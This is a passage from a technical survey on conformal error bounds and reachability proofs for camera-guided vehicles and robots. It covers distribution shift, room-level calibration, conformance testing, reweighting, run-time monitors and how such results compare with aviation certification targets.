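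Measuring the distance between error distributions takes labelled data from the new setting, because computing an error requires knowing the true state. Unlabelled images can look normal even when every estimate is wrong. Suppose a bump turns the taxiing aircraft's camera by 2°, and the network therefore overestimates the heading by 2°. Under the steering law from the first worked example, the aircraft settles about 1.2 m off the centre line, where the law's two terms cancel. Its images then match those from a correctly mounted camera on an aircraft 1.2 m off the line with a 2° heading error, and the calibration data may well contain many such images. Only an independent measurement of the heading would reveal the fault.

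Even with labels, the distance is hard to estimate. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls estimating it impractical without the formulas for both distributions. An engineer with enough labelled runs from the new setting could instead count how many stay within the error limits. The total variation formula is therefore more useful for explaining why small changes matter than for certifying a particular vehicle.

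### Measured losses under new light, weather and cameras

Watson and colleagues compared TaxiNet's whole control loop in bright light and in darkness, and Sun and colleagues measured the effect of a larger image buffer in real flights. Most recent measurements of coverage, however, use separate images instead of a moving vehicle. Taylor and colleagues tested YOLOv8x, a widely used object detector, without retraining it. They chose the confidence score above which a detection counts, again so that the detector would miss at most 20% of objects on average.

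| Images used to set the threshold | Images used for testing | Share of objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear days | Night | 28% to 36% |
| All weather types together | Fog | 25.1% |
| Each weather type separately | Same weather type | 18.8% to 19.4% |

The first row uses BDD100K, and the others use DAWN, a collection of traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. The fog result shows the effect of a hidden cause, because the calibration data included fog but a single threshold controlled only the average miss rate over all weather types. In fog, the miss rate exceeded 20% in 98% of 200 random splits of the data.

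How bad an image looks to a person poorly predicts the loss of coverage. *Beyond Confidence* (2025) tested image classifiers that output a set of possible labels. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, motion blur reduced coverage from 92.3% to 77.2%. On the larger ImageNet, heavy fog left coverage almost unchanged, at 91.1% compared with 90.0%. The CIFAR-100 loss implies a distance of at least 0.15 per image, 150 times the difference in the 90-step example.

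Moving from rendered images to real ones can cause even larger losses. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) studies a network that finds 11 known points on a spacecraft in an image. A conformal method draws a disc around each estimated point and returns the set of all positions and orientations that would put every point inside its disc. Accurate labels are unavailable in orbit, so engineers have to calibrate on rendered images.

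The radius of each disc is $\tau/p$, where $p$ is the network's confidence in the point and $\tau$ is a threshold from calibration. If $\tau$ is 2 pixels and the confidence is 0.5, the disc has a radius of 4 pixels. If the network is 10 pixels off on a real image but its confidence is still 0.5, the true point lies outside the disc. The disc would widen if the network's confidence fell as its errors grew, but its confidence may not fall on images unlike those it was trained on.

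Sometimes no position fits all the discs, and the empty result at least warns the operator. Chenni and colleagues also counted silent failures, in which the set looks normal but excludes the true position or orientation. These made up as much as 43.5% of the real test images when they calibrated on rendered images, but at most 3.3% when they calibrated on rendered images altered to look real.

### When the planner changes the view

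A vehicle's controller or planner determines where the camera goes, so a new planner can change the images even if the surroundings and the camera stay the same. In *Perceive with Confidence*, Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025) call this problem closed-loop distribution shift and examine it for a robot that walks through rooms it has never seen.

Calibration itself can change the images. Suppose an engineer records a robot's errors and then enlarges the obstacles on its map to allow for them. The planner now steers the robot away from gaps it used to go through, so the robot sees the furniture from new positions. The recorded runs no longer represent the robot's behaviour, and the error bound may be too low for the new views.

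Error bounds that depend on the state offer some protection against a change in the images. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which a new controller visits different states but the distribution of errors at each state stays the same. A bound that held for every state in a region would still hold under the new controller, but a measured bound depends on how often earlier runs visited each state, and the new controller may spend more time where errors are largest. The paper therefore divides the states into small regions, assumes that the error distribution changes only gradually within each, and adds a margin that grows with the region's size.

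### Calibrating on rooms instead of runs

Mei and colleagues avoid the dependence on the planner by giving each room a single score. Their robot, a four-legged Unitree Go1, has to cross an 8 m by 8 m room without hitting any chairs. A network called 3DETR uses depth camera measurements to draw boxes around obstacles. The calibration has four steps.

1. The team generates 400 simulated rooms, each with one to five randomly placed chairs, and chooses 400 robot positions to test in every room.
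2. At each position, they compare the network's boxes with the true positions of the visible chairs.
3. The room's score is the smallest distance $q$ by which they must extend every box on each side so that the boxes cover all visible parts of the chairs from all 400 positions.
4. They compute a conformal bound on the 400 room scores and extend the boxes in new rooms by that amount.

If $S$ is the set of tested positions, the score of room $i$ is

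$$U_i = \min\{q : \text{the boxes extended by } q \text{ cover the visible obstacles from every } s \in S\}.$$

The score depends on the room, the camera and the network, but not on the robot's path, so changing the planner doesn't change the distribution of scores. If a new room is exchangeable with the calibration rooms, the extended boxes cover every visible obstacle from all tested positions with the chosen probability. Mei and colleagues set the permitted risk at 15% and chose a higher-ranked score to have 99% confidence in the calibration set.

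Taking the worst case over 400 positions extends the boxes by 0.75 m on each side, compared with 0.05 m for a version that limits the average error rate over rooms and positions. Boxes this large could block the whole room, so the robot combines views. If each extended box contains the true obstacle, so does the area where the boxes overlap. For example, if a chair's box spans 3 to 5 m along a wall in one view and 4 to 6 m in another, the chair must be between 4 and 5 m. Combining views this way works only for obstacles that don't move.

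The robot had no collisions in 100 new simulated rooms. Its misdetection rate, the share of runs in which the planner's free space overlapped an obstacle at any time, stayed within every limit tested, while the averaging version's rate exceeded every limit.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the planner, because the averaging version limits errors per position, whereas the test counts a run as a failure after one error anywhere along the path. Even if the robot visited each position as often as the calibration did, a 15% error rate per position could lead to an error in most runs. The planner does contribute to the difference, though. When Mei and colleagues increased the closed-loop shift in simulation, the averaging version had more collisions, while their own method was robust to the shift.

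### From simulated rooms to real ones

Calibrating on rooms keeps the error bound valid when the planner changes, but it still requires new rooms to come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. Mei and colleagues tested this requirement by applying a calibration done in simulation to a physical robot. They used depth measurements instead of colour images because depth differs less between simulation and reality.

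| | Average speed | Rooms | Collisions or unsafe runs, room-based calibration | Collisions, averaging version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 0.4 m/s | 30 | 10% | 50% |
| Faster test | 1.5 m/s | 15 | 20% | 66.7% |

The 20% collision rate in the faster test is above the permitted 15%, but it reflects collisions in only three of 15 rooms. If the true rate were exactly 15%, three or more collisions in 15 rooms would occur about 40% of the time. The first test is equally weak evidence that the guarantee holds. With three unsafe runs in 30, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 2% to 27%.

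Besides the camera, the number of chairs also differed between the simulated and real rooms. The real rooms in the first test contained four to eight chairs, compared with one to five during calibration. Strictly speaking, the guarantee therefore did not apply, although the observed rate was within the limit.

Perception may not have caused all three unsafe runs. In the first test, the averaging version misdetected an obstacle in all 30 rooms. Mei and colleagues report that their method reduced misdetections by 93.3%, which leaves two rooms, so at least one of the unsafe runs seems to have had no misdetection. The safety theorem also assumes that the robot knows its own position and that the planner has an accurate model of its motion, and either assumption could have failed.

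The method also relies on the tested positions to represent all the others. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that testing every possible position is infeasible. A robot can take a new depth measurement while moving between two tested positions, and the theorem doesn't cover an error that occurs only there. For the faster test, they kept the same positions and increased the speeds, reasoning that the calibration would still hold. This is true only if speed doesn't affect the measurements, for example through motion blur or a delay between the camera and the planner.

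## Testing and adapting a perception model for a new environment

A perception model built in one environment may also describe a new one, in which case the safety proof still holds. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues use labelled runs from the new environment to estimate how likely the model is to fit. Other methods adjust the error limits, keep a separate model for each condition, or check for violated assumptions while the vehicle is moving.

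### A safety bound and a test of its premise

The method has three steps.

1. Peper and colleagues divide the true states and the estimates into bins. From labelled data in the first environment, they compute a confidence interval for the probability of each estimate in each state. These intervals and the equations of motion form an interval MDP.
2. A model checker computes $1-\beta$, the lowest probability of safety that the interval MDP allows.
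3. They record runs in the new environment and compute $1-\gamma$, the probability that its estimate probabilities lie inside the intervals.

The resulting claim has one probability inside another:

$$P\big(\,P(\text{a run in the new environment is safe}) \ge 1-\beta\,\big) \ge 1-\gamma.$$

The inner probability describes how often runs are safe, and the outer one is a degree of belief about the new environment, given the new data and a prior assumption. The inner probability in the printed theorem refers to the first environment, but the proof is about the new one. The team chose a Bayesian estimate because an ordinary significance test would only show whether the two environments differ detectably.

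### Adding the new counts

Suppose that a state has $K$ estimate bins with unknown probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$. The Dirichlet distribution is a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Peper and colleagues start from $\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)$, which treats every such list as equally likely. If $n_i$ of the new estimates fall in bin $i$, the updated distribution is

$$\mathrm{Dir}(1+n_1,\; \dots,\; 1+n_K).$$

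The state's conformance is the probability, under this distribution, that every $p_i$ lies inside its interval. It has no simple formula, so the team estimates it by drawing random lists of $p_i$ values from the distribution and calculating the fraction of lists in which every value lies inside its interval.

For example, a network might read a centred aircraft as left of the line, centred, or right of it. Suppose the model from the first environment allows a probability of 5% to 20% for each wrong reading and 60% to 90% for the correct one.

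| New readings (left, centre, right) | Updated distribution | Conformance |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 80, 10 | Dir(11, 81, 11) | 96% |
| 10, 60, 30 | Dir(11, 61, 31) | 0.8% |
| 40, 320, 40 | Dir(41, 321, 41) | 99.997% |

The first and third rows have the same proportions, but the larger sample leaves less doubt that the true probabilities are inside the intervals.

With few images, the prior strongly affects the updated probabilities. In an illustration by Peper and colleagues, 28 estimates fall into four of 11 bins, but the update still gives the other seven bins a combined expected probability of 7/39, or 18%. A state can therefore fail the test mainly because it has too little data.

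### What the test could tell apart

The first experiment uses a simulated agent without a camera. The agent moves in a 12-by-12 square and has to come within 2 units of a waypoint in under 100 steps without hitting a barrier. It knows its own position but receives noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. The team divided the square into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates at each. They then created new environments by adding a constant bias to the noise, and recorded 1,000 runs in each.

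| Bias | Environments | Success rate | Conformance (median over states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 to 3.00 | 10 | 50.5% falling to 2.5% | 0 |

The method separated shifted from unshifted environments perfectly, but the test was easy. Peper and colleagues counted an environment as shifted only if the confidence interval for its success rate lay entirely outside the model checker's range of 58% to 100%. They left out biases between 0 and 2.45 because these gave no conclusive label. A bias of 2.45 is larger than the 2-unit target radius and halves the success rate. Twelve ordinary test runs would almost certainly reveal such a large drop without any model. The experiment doesn't show whether the method can detect a drop from 100% to 95%.

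The safety bound is also loose. For an agent starting in the corner farthest from the waypoint, the model checker proved a success probability of at least 69%, while every observed run without bias succeeded. The bound depends heavily on the size of the grid tiles. In a separate comparison, it was 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide, 6.7% with 0.8, 69.5% with 0.75 and 99.98% with 0.5. The main experiment also used tiles of 0.5, and the paper does not explain why the bound there is so much lower.

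The second experiment uses Mountain Car with noisy images and a position-estimating network from Waite and colleagues. Peper and colleagues report a proved probability of 99.91% of reaching the goal, at position 0.45, from two example states. In these states the car is at positions 0.2 and 0.3, already moving towards the goal at 0.07 and 0.06 per step. Under the benchmark's standard equations of motion, a car in either state reaches the goal within four steps even at full reverse thrust, so these two results hold whatever position the network estimates. The estimates do matter in the usual task, where the car starts at rest in the valley. Peper and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear systems like this one are hard to verify because the model becomes either too large or too conservative.

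### From one state to the whole model

The theorem requires every state to conform at once. Peper and colleagues state it for their most conservative way of combining conformance values across states, but their experiments report the median because states with little data have low and unstable values. However, a median of 0.78 is compatible with zero conformance in almost half the states, and the agent may pass through those states in every run.

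Even the lowest value over all states would be too optimistic. If each state has its own prior and errors are independent from frame to frame, the probability that all states conform is the product of the separate values:

$$P(\text{all states conform}) = \prod_{s} P(\text{state } s \text{ conforms}).$$

If the probability in each of the 576 states were 96%, as in the first row of the example, the product would be about one in a billion. A joint probability of 95% requires a probability of about 99.991% in every state.

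The measured values are far below that. The median is 0.78, so at least half the states have a value of 0.78 or less, and the product over 576 states is below $10^{-31}$. The runs may not have visited every tile, but even with only 100 visited states the product would be at most 4 in a million. These figures mean that this amount of data cannot confirm the theorem's premise. They don't indicate danger, because they come from environments with no shift, in which every run succeeded.

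More data can raise the conformance if the true probabilities lie well inside the intervals. In the example, 400 images per state would be enough, or about 230,000 for the whole grid. If a true probability lies just outside its interval, more data will lower the conformance towards zero.

The intervals from the first environment have a similar problem. Peper and colleagues divide the permitted risk by the number of estimate bins in a state, so their 95% confidence applies to each state separately. About 50 of Mountain Car's 1,008 tiles could therefore have at least one wrong interval. In the braking study, Cleaveland and colleagues divide the risk by the number of distance bins, so their confidence covers the whole model. Their detector has only two outputs, so each bin needs one interval. The same correction for Mountain Car would have to cover 11 estimate bins in each of 1,008 tiles, or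 11,088 intervals.

| Correction for Mountain Car at 95% confidence | Risk per interval | Width around 50%, from 100 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Within one state | 0.45% | 14 points either way |
| Over all states | 0.00045% | 22 points either way |

Wider intervals would make conformance easier to show but would lower the proved probability of safety. Cleaveland and colleagues also widen each interval to allow for variation within a bin, which the other method does not do.

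The 1,000 labelled runs also measure safety directly. All of them succeeded, so the success rate is at least 99.5% at 99% confidence, a much stronger result than the 69% from the model. The model is more useful for cases the runs do not cover, such as a different starting point.

### What the other remedies must know

An engineer who can record labelled runs in the new environment can calibrate again. The alternatives are useful when such runs are scarce or conditions keep changing.

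| Remedy | What the engineer must know | Data needed besides the original calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction | How much more or less likely each calibration case is in the new environment | Unlabelled cases from the new environment, if this ratio has to be estimated |
| Robust conformal prediction | A limit on how far the distribution can change | None |
| One model per condition | Every condition that can occur | Labelled images from each condition |
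| Run-time monitors | Which assumptions the proof needs and how to check them | Recorded runs for tuning the monitors |

### Weighting the calibration runs

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new environment. Let $x$ be the observed conditions of a case, such as the time of day. The likelihood ratio $w(x)$ is its probability in the new environment divided by its probability during calibration. Calibration case $i$ receives the weight

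$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x_{\text{new}})}.$$

The new error bound is the smallest score $q$ for which the cases with scores up to $q$ have at least $1-\alpha$ of the total weight. The new case has a share of this weight, but its score is treated as infinite, so the bound is infinite if that share exceeds $\alpha$.

In the earlier day and night example, 10% of the calibration runs were at night and the bound covered only half of them. If the share of night driving rises to 30%, each night run is weighted by a ratio of 3 and each daytime run by a ratio of 7/9. To keep overall coverage at 95%, the bound then rises until it covers about 83% of night runs, because $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.83 \approx 0.95$. Weighting cannot adjust the bound for snow if it never snowed during calibration.

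Unequal weights also make the sample less informative. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2},$$

which gives about 1,040 runs in this example, and only 185 if 90% of driving takes place at night. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that the largest ratio is not what determines the reliability of one particular bound. What matters is how much the ratio varies overall and its average over the part of the new population where it is highest. A very large ratio that almost never occurs therefore does limited harm.

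The method assumes that errors under given conditions $x$ have the same distribution as before. If $x$ is a coarse description such as "night", the ratio is easy to estimate, but the assumption is doubtful because the new nights may be foggier. The assumption is more plausible if $x$ is the whole image, but the ratio is then extremely hard to estimate. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) attributes the limited practical use of such methods to this difficulty in high-dimensional spaces. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) proves bounds on the actual risk that account for both errors in the estimated weights and changes in the error distribution under given conditions.

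If the calibration result changes the vehicle's behaviour, for example when a robot enlarges the obstacles on its map, the new distribution depends on the calibration data. Standard weighting doesn't account for this. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) treats it as a separate problem called feedback covariate shift.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the weights on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, without a control loop. They aimed for 90% coverage and shifted the distributions of two of the five input variables. Coverage fell to 82.2% with the ordinary bound but was 90.8% with the correct weights, although the weighted coverage varied more across random splits of the data.

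### Allowing for a limited change

In robust conformal prediction, the engineer assumes a limit on the distance between the old and new distributions and raises the error bound enough to cover every change within that limit. This method does not require a likelihood ratio.

With total variation distance, the coverage-loss formula gives the correction. If the distance is at most 0.03, a bound with 98% coverage under the old conditions still has at least 95% under the new ones. With 1,500 calibration runs, that means using the 1,471st smallest score instead of the 1,426th. If the distance could be 0.05 or more, no finite bound is guaranteed to have 95% coverage.

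Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio under the new distribution. Looking only at whether a run stays within its limits cannot increase this divergence. If it is at most $\rho$, an old coverage of $b > 0.95$ therefore guarantees a new coverage of 95% when

$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{b} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{1-b} \ge \rho.$$

For $\rho = 0.05$, an old coverage of 99.2% is enough, which corresponds to the 1,489th smallest score. A divergence of 0.05 allows a total variation distance of up to about 0.16, so the first formula would give no finite bound.

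Once the limits are higher, the reachable-set calculation proceeds as before. Calibration data from the old environment cannot justify the choice of $\rho$, which is the weak point of this approach. Divergence also adds up over a run, so a total of 0.05 over 90 steps allows about 0.00056 per step. A mistake with a probability of 1.35% instead of 1% at every step reaches that limit.

### One perception model per condition

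Watson and colleagues divide TaxiNet's images into bright and dark sets and build a separate Markov chain from each. The network estimates the heading class correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. When the aircraft is centred and straight, the network classifies it as centred but pointing left in 621 dark images and correctly in 499.

They call a fixed number of steps under one condition a scenario. A vector $b$ lists the probability of failing during the scenario from each starting state, and a matrix $A$ lists the probabilities of ending in each safe state. Two scenarios in a row have the summary

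$$(A_1 A_2,\; b_1 + A_1 b_2),$$

because the aircraft either fails in the first scenario or survives it and fails in the second. Once the model checker has analysed each condition, any known sequence of conditions takes only matrix multiplication. The table gives the highest failure probability for an aircraft that starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%.

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Failure probability |
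|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |

If the order is unknown, Watson and colleagues look for a set of starting distributions with two properties. From any distribution in the set, every scenario fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and an aircraft that survives has a distribution in the same set. Its chance of surviving each further scenario is then at least $1-\varepsilon$, so after $k$ scenarios in any order,

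$$P(\text{failure}) \le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

For TaxiNet in changing light, one such set has $\varepsilon = 0.306$, and the bound already reaches 84% after five scenarios, or 100 steps. For bright light alone, a set with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ gives a bound of 4.9% over the same period.

Separate models cover only the listed conditions, but the light at sunset passes through many levels between bright and dark. Watson and colleagues leave such gradual changes to future work. Their probabilities are also point estimates without confidence intervals, and dividing the images among more conditions would make each estimate less certain.

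### Monitoring the assumptions during a run

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, prove a system safe under explicit assumptions, then check those assumptions while the system is running. A monitor for each assumption estimates the probability that it holds, and they combine these estimates into one confidence in the proof. If the proof needs two assumptions with estimates of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, they can multiply these to get 0.72. This is correct if the assumptions are independent, but otherwise the probability that both hold could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8.

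The monitors use a sequence of measurements, whereas TaxiNet's guard checks one image at a time. A sequence can reveal faults that no single image shows. In the earlier example of the turned camera, the network keeps reporting a heading error of 2°. At 5 m/s, an aircraft with that heading would move 1.7 m sideways in ten seconds, but the position estimate stays the same. A monitor that compares the estimates with the equations of motion could detect the contradiction.

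Ruchkin and colleagues tested two simulated control loops, neither of which used a camera. In the first, Mountain Car, the position and speed readings were distorted and the hill was sometimes steeper than the proof assumed. In the second, an underwater vehicle followed a pipeline, with a 33% chance that a fin would jam. One monitor estimated whether the system was in the region where the proof had succeeded, and the other estimated whether recent measurements fitted the model. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen moment with a safe outcome received a higher confidence than one with an unsafe outcome. Guessing would give 0.50.

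| Confidence based on | Mountain Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Verified region | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Fit to the model | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of both | 0.78 | 0.82 |

When the assumptions failed, the system still stayed safe 18% of the time in Mountain Car and 6% underwater, so a broken assumption was a good predictor of failure. The confidence values were less accurate, and their product overstated the probability of safety by up to about 18 percentage points in both systems. Tuning the monitors to be more cautious removed the overstatement for the underwater vehicle but barely changed it for Mountain Car, where the errors were concentrated among predictions above 90%. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning that could trigger a backup controller or a call for human help, rather than as the final judgement on whether the system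 is safe.

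## What the combined safety claim covers

A conformal error bound and a reachable-set proof together support a claim such as "a run stays safe with probability at least 95%". The claim depends on six premises, only some of which are proved mathematically.

### Six premises and a conclusion

Take a vehicle with dynamics $f$, controller $k$, a set of starting states $R_0$ and error limits $H(x)$.

1. The vehicle moves as $f$ predicts.
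2. The vehicle uses the controller $k$ that the verifier analysed.
3. Under the calibration conditions, a run respects the error limits at every step with probability at least 95%.
4. Runs in use come from the same distribution as the calibration runs.
5. A run lasts at most $T$ steps.
6. The verification tool is sound, and none of the sets it computed contains an unsafe state.

Therefore, a run in use is safe with probability at least 95%.

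If premises 3 and 4 hold, the next run has at least a 95% chance of staying within the error limits. If premises 1, 2 and 6 also hold, then by the reachable-set theorem every such run stays inside the computed sets for the $T$ steps of premise 5. The proof of this inference does not establish the premises themselves, and how well they are supported depends partly on whether the vehicle is simulated or real.

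| Premise | Mountain Car simulation | Real vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dynamics | Known, because the simulator uses the same equations | Estimated from measurements and partly assumed |
| 2. Controller | Known | Checked against the installed software |
| 3. Error limits | Estimated from 1,500 runs | Estimated from recorded runs |
| 4. Same distribution | Ensured by random sampling | Assumed |
| 5. Length of run | Chosen (90 steps) | Chosen |
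| 6. Sound tool | Proved for the algorithm, assumed for the program | Proved for the algorithm, assumed for the program |

The racing car studied by Geng and colleagues shows what premise 1 involves in practice. In their equations, they assume that the tyres never slip, and they take the constants for acceleration and motor power from earlier measurements. If a real car slid in the corner, it could leave the computed sets even with perfect perception.

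An engineer can weaken this premise by measuring the model's errors too. The model error at each step of a recorded run is the difference between the actual next state and $f(x_t, u_t)$. If a conformal bound on the largest model error per run has a risk of 2.5%, and the perception limits have a risk of 2.5%, the total risk is still 5%. The reachable sets become larger, because the verifier has to add the model error at every step.

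The controller appears in the proof and steered the calibration runs. A software update that changes the steering therefore invalidates the reachable sets in the proof and may also invalidate the error limits from those runs.

Recorded runs provide an easy check on the premises that don't concern perception. If a run starts in $R_0$ and all its errors stay within the limits, but the vehicle still leaves the computed sets, then premise 1, 2 or 6 must be false. One such run is enough to reveal a mistake in the equations or a bug in the verifier.

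Premise 5, the time limit, is easy to overlook. The racing car's controller acts ten times per second, so the 50 steps in its proof cover five seconds. If a vehicle makes ten independent runs, each with a 95% chance of staying safe, the chance that all ten stay safe is about 60%. An invariant doesn't remove the time limit, because it protects the vehicle only while the errors stay within their bounds. If each 90-step stretch of a drive had an independent 5% chance of an excessive error, a long enough drive would almost certainly include one.

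### Every starting state, or most of them

The reachable-set calculation and the error bound treat the starting state differently. The calculation covers all of them:

$$\text{for every } x_0 \in R_0: \quad \|v_t\| \le H(x_t) \text{ for all } t \le T \;\Rightarrow\; x_t \in R_t \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

The error bound holds with a probability that averages over random starting states and random errors together:

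$$P_{x_0,\,v}\big(\|v_t\| \le H(x_t) \text{ for all } t \le T\big) \ge 0.95.$$

As with the CartPole cells, a particular starting state can have a much lower chance of safety than 95%, or none at all. The two together therefore do not imply that the vehicle is safe with probability at least 95% from every starting state.

Suppose the taxiing aircraft can join the runway at several entrances, and only 2% of runs use the one beside a crossing. The crossing hides the painted markings, so the network always misreads the images there and the aircraft always leaves the runway. Of 1,500 calibration runs, about 30 start at this entrance, and suppose they have the 30 largest errors. With a 5% risk, the conformal bound is the 1,426th smallest error, so the 74 largest errors, including all those from this entrance, don't affect it.

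| | Entrance at the crossing | Other entrances | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration runs | 30 | 1,470 | 1,500 |
| Runs above the error limit | 30 | 44 | 74 |
| Share above the limit | 100% | 3.0% | 4.9% |

The verifier may then prove that an aircraft at any entrance stays on the runway if its perception errors are within the limit. Both this result and the 95% claim are true, even though every aircraft that enters at the crossing leaves the runway. If air traffic control closed the other entrances, every run would fail.

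The claim does limit how common such starting states can be. Let $r(x_0)$ be the chance that a run from $x_0$ exceeds the error limits. Its average over starting states is at most 5%, so for any $c > 0$,

$$P\big(r(x_0) \ge c\big) \le \frac{0.05}{c}.$$

At most 5% of runs can begin in states where an excessive error is certain, and at most 10% in states where it has at least a 50% chance of occurring. A larger share of either would by itself push the average probability of an excessive error above 5%.

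An engineer who suspects a problem at a particular entrance can calibrate it separately. Thirty runs are enough for a finite bound with a 5% risk, and the bound here would be the largest of the 30 scores. The reachable sets from that entrance would then extend beyond the runway edge, and the proof would correctly fail. Separate calibration works for a short list of entrances but not for a continuous range of positions, where an engineer can only group nearby positions and obtain an average for each group.

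Earlier work verified the Mountain Car controller with exact measurements for starting positions from −0.59 to −0.45. Geng and colleagues use only −0.55 to −0.45, because the controller can be unstable outside that range. Their safety claim therefore does not cover a car that starts at −0.57, even if its camera works well.

### Confidence outside, chance of safety inside

The test of a new environment in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* led to a claim with one probability inside another. The same paper proves a similar claim for the environment that supplied the original data:

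$$P_{\text{data}}\big(\,P_{\text{run}}(\text{safe}) \ge 1-\beta\,\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

As with the 66 clean test runs, the inner probability is about the next run and the outer one is about the data. With $\alpha = 0.01$, if many engineers each collected their own data and followed the procedure, at most about 1% of them would get a false claim. The outer probability here is a long-run frequency, whereas in the test of a new environment it was a degree of belief.

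Multiplying the safety probability by the confidence level hides a difference that matters to fleet operators. A claim of 99.9% safety with 99% confidence and a claim of 99% safety with 99.9% confidence both give a product of 98.9%. Under the first claim, there is a 1% risk that the data were misleading, in which case every aircraft with these error limits could fail more often than one run in a thousand. Under the second, that risk is 0.1%, but the claim allows one failure in every hundred runs. The risk of failure on each run averages out over many flights, but the risk of misleading data does not, because all the flights rely on the same error limits.

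The same data can support many such pairs. If 1,500 independent runs all succeed, an engineer can make any one of these claims:

| Confidence | Failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.20% |
| 99% | 0.31% |
| 99.9% | 0.46% |

The engineer should choose the confidence level before seeing the results. Here, raising it enough to cut the risk of a false claim by a factor of 50 only roughly doubles the failure rate that the claim allows.

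### From 500 violations to one in a million

A 95% guarantee per run permits an average of 500 runs with an excessive error in every 10,000. Not all of these runs end in a crash. A crash requires the vehicle to leave its reachable sets, and it can leave them only after an excessive error, so

$$P(\text{crash}) \le P(\text{leaves the sets}) \le P(\text{excessive error}) \le 5\%.$$

These probabilities can differ widely, as in the simulated landings, where estimates regularly broke the contract but all 30 flights were safe. The test coverage that Geng and colleagues report concerns the third probability. In their seven-region Mountain Car result, 95.2% coverage means that about 96 of the 2,000 test runs exceeded an error limit somewhere. The coverage figure does not measure how many of those runs left the computed sets.

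Estimating how often an excessive error leads to a crash gives no stronger a claim than counting crashes across all runs. Suppose 500 of 10,000 runs include an excessive error, and no run crashes. At 95% confidence, the chance of a crash after an excessive error is then below about $3/500$, or 0.6%. Multiplying this by the 5% rate of such errors gives 0.03%. Counting crashes in all 10,000 runs gives the same 0.03%, or $3/10{,}000$.

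Rare failures need far more data. The argument used for the 66 clean test runs gives the number. To claim a failure rate below $p$ with 95% confidence, an engineer needs $n$ independent runs without a failure, where $(1-p)^n$ is at most 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The last column below gives the time needed to make the runs one after another, if each is a 16-second taxi run.

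| Rate to rule out | Runs without a failure | Continuous taxiing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 80 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5.5 days |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 1.5 years |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 1,500 years |

The number of runs needed is the same whether a "failure" is a crash or a violation of an error limit fixed in advance. It is also the same if the engineer sets the limit at the largest error seen in the runs. A single violation of a fixed limit raises the number needed for the one-in-a-million claim from about 3 million to 4.7 million.

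Simulation makes 3 million independent runs feasible, but they then support a claim about the simulator.

### The aviation target

Under European certification guidance for large aeroplanes (AMC 25.1309), a catastrophic failure should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The limit for a hazardous failure, the next category down, is one in ten million.

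Suppose an aircraft makes one camera-guided run on each two-hour flight. A failure rate of one in a million per run is then one in two million per flight hour, 500 times the target for catastrophic failures. The 95% claim allows a failure rate of up to 2.5% per flight hour, which is 25 million times the target. Showing by testing alone that the system meets the target, at 95% confidence, would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft.

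The comparison is stricter than the one a certification authority would make. The target applies to the consequence for the whole aircraft, so a second sensor or an attentive pilot can help meet it. Leaving a taxiway at 5 m/s may also fall into a less severe category. If the camera system fails once in 10,000 hours and an independent backup is unavailable for one in 100,000 of those failures, the combined rate is once in a billion hours. This calculation holds only if the two systems fail independently, which they don't if fog blinds both. In its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, the European aviation regulator EASA tells applicants to check that supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors.

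### What the regulator asks for

In that concept paper, EASA said it would initially accept only applications whose machine-learning parts contain no items at development assurance levels A or B. These are the two most demanding levels, generally associated with failures that could be catastrophic or hazardous. The agency cited limited operating experience as one reason and said it would revisit the restriction.

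Several of its requirements closely match the premises above. For example, performance figures used in a quantitative safety assessment should give a conservative estimate of the probability of failure. An uncorrected conformal bound meets this requirement poorly, and the version with a confidence level meets it better, because almost half of all calibration sets give an uncorrected bound with less coverage than the stated 95%.

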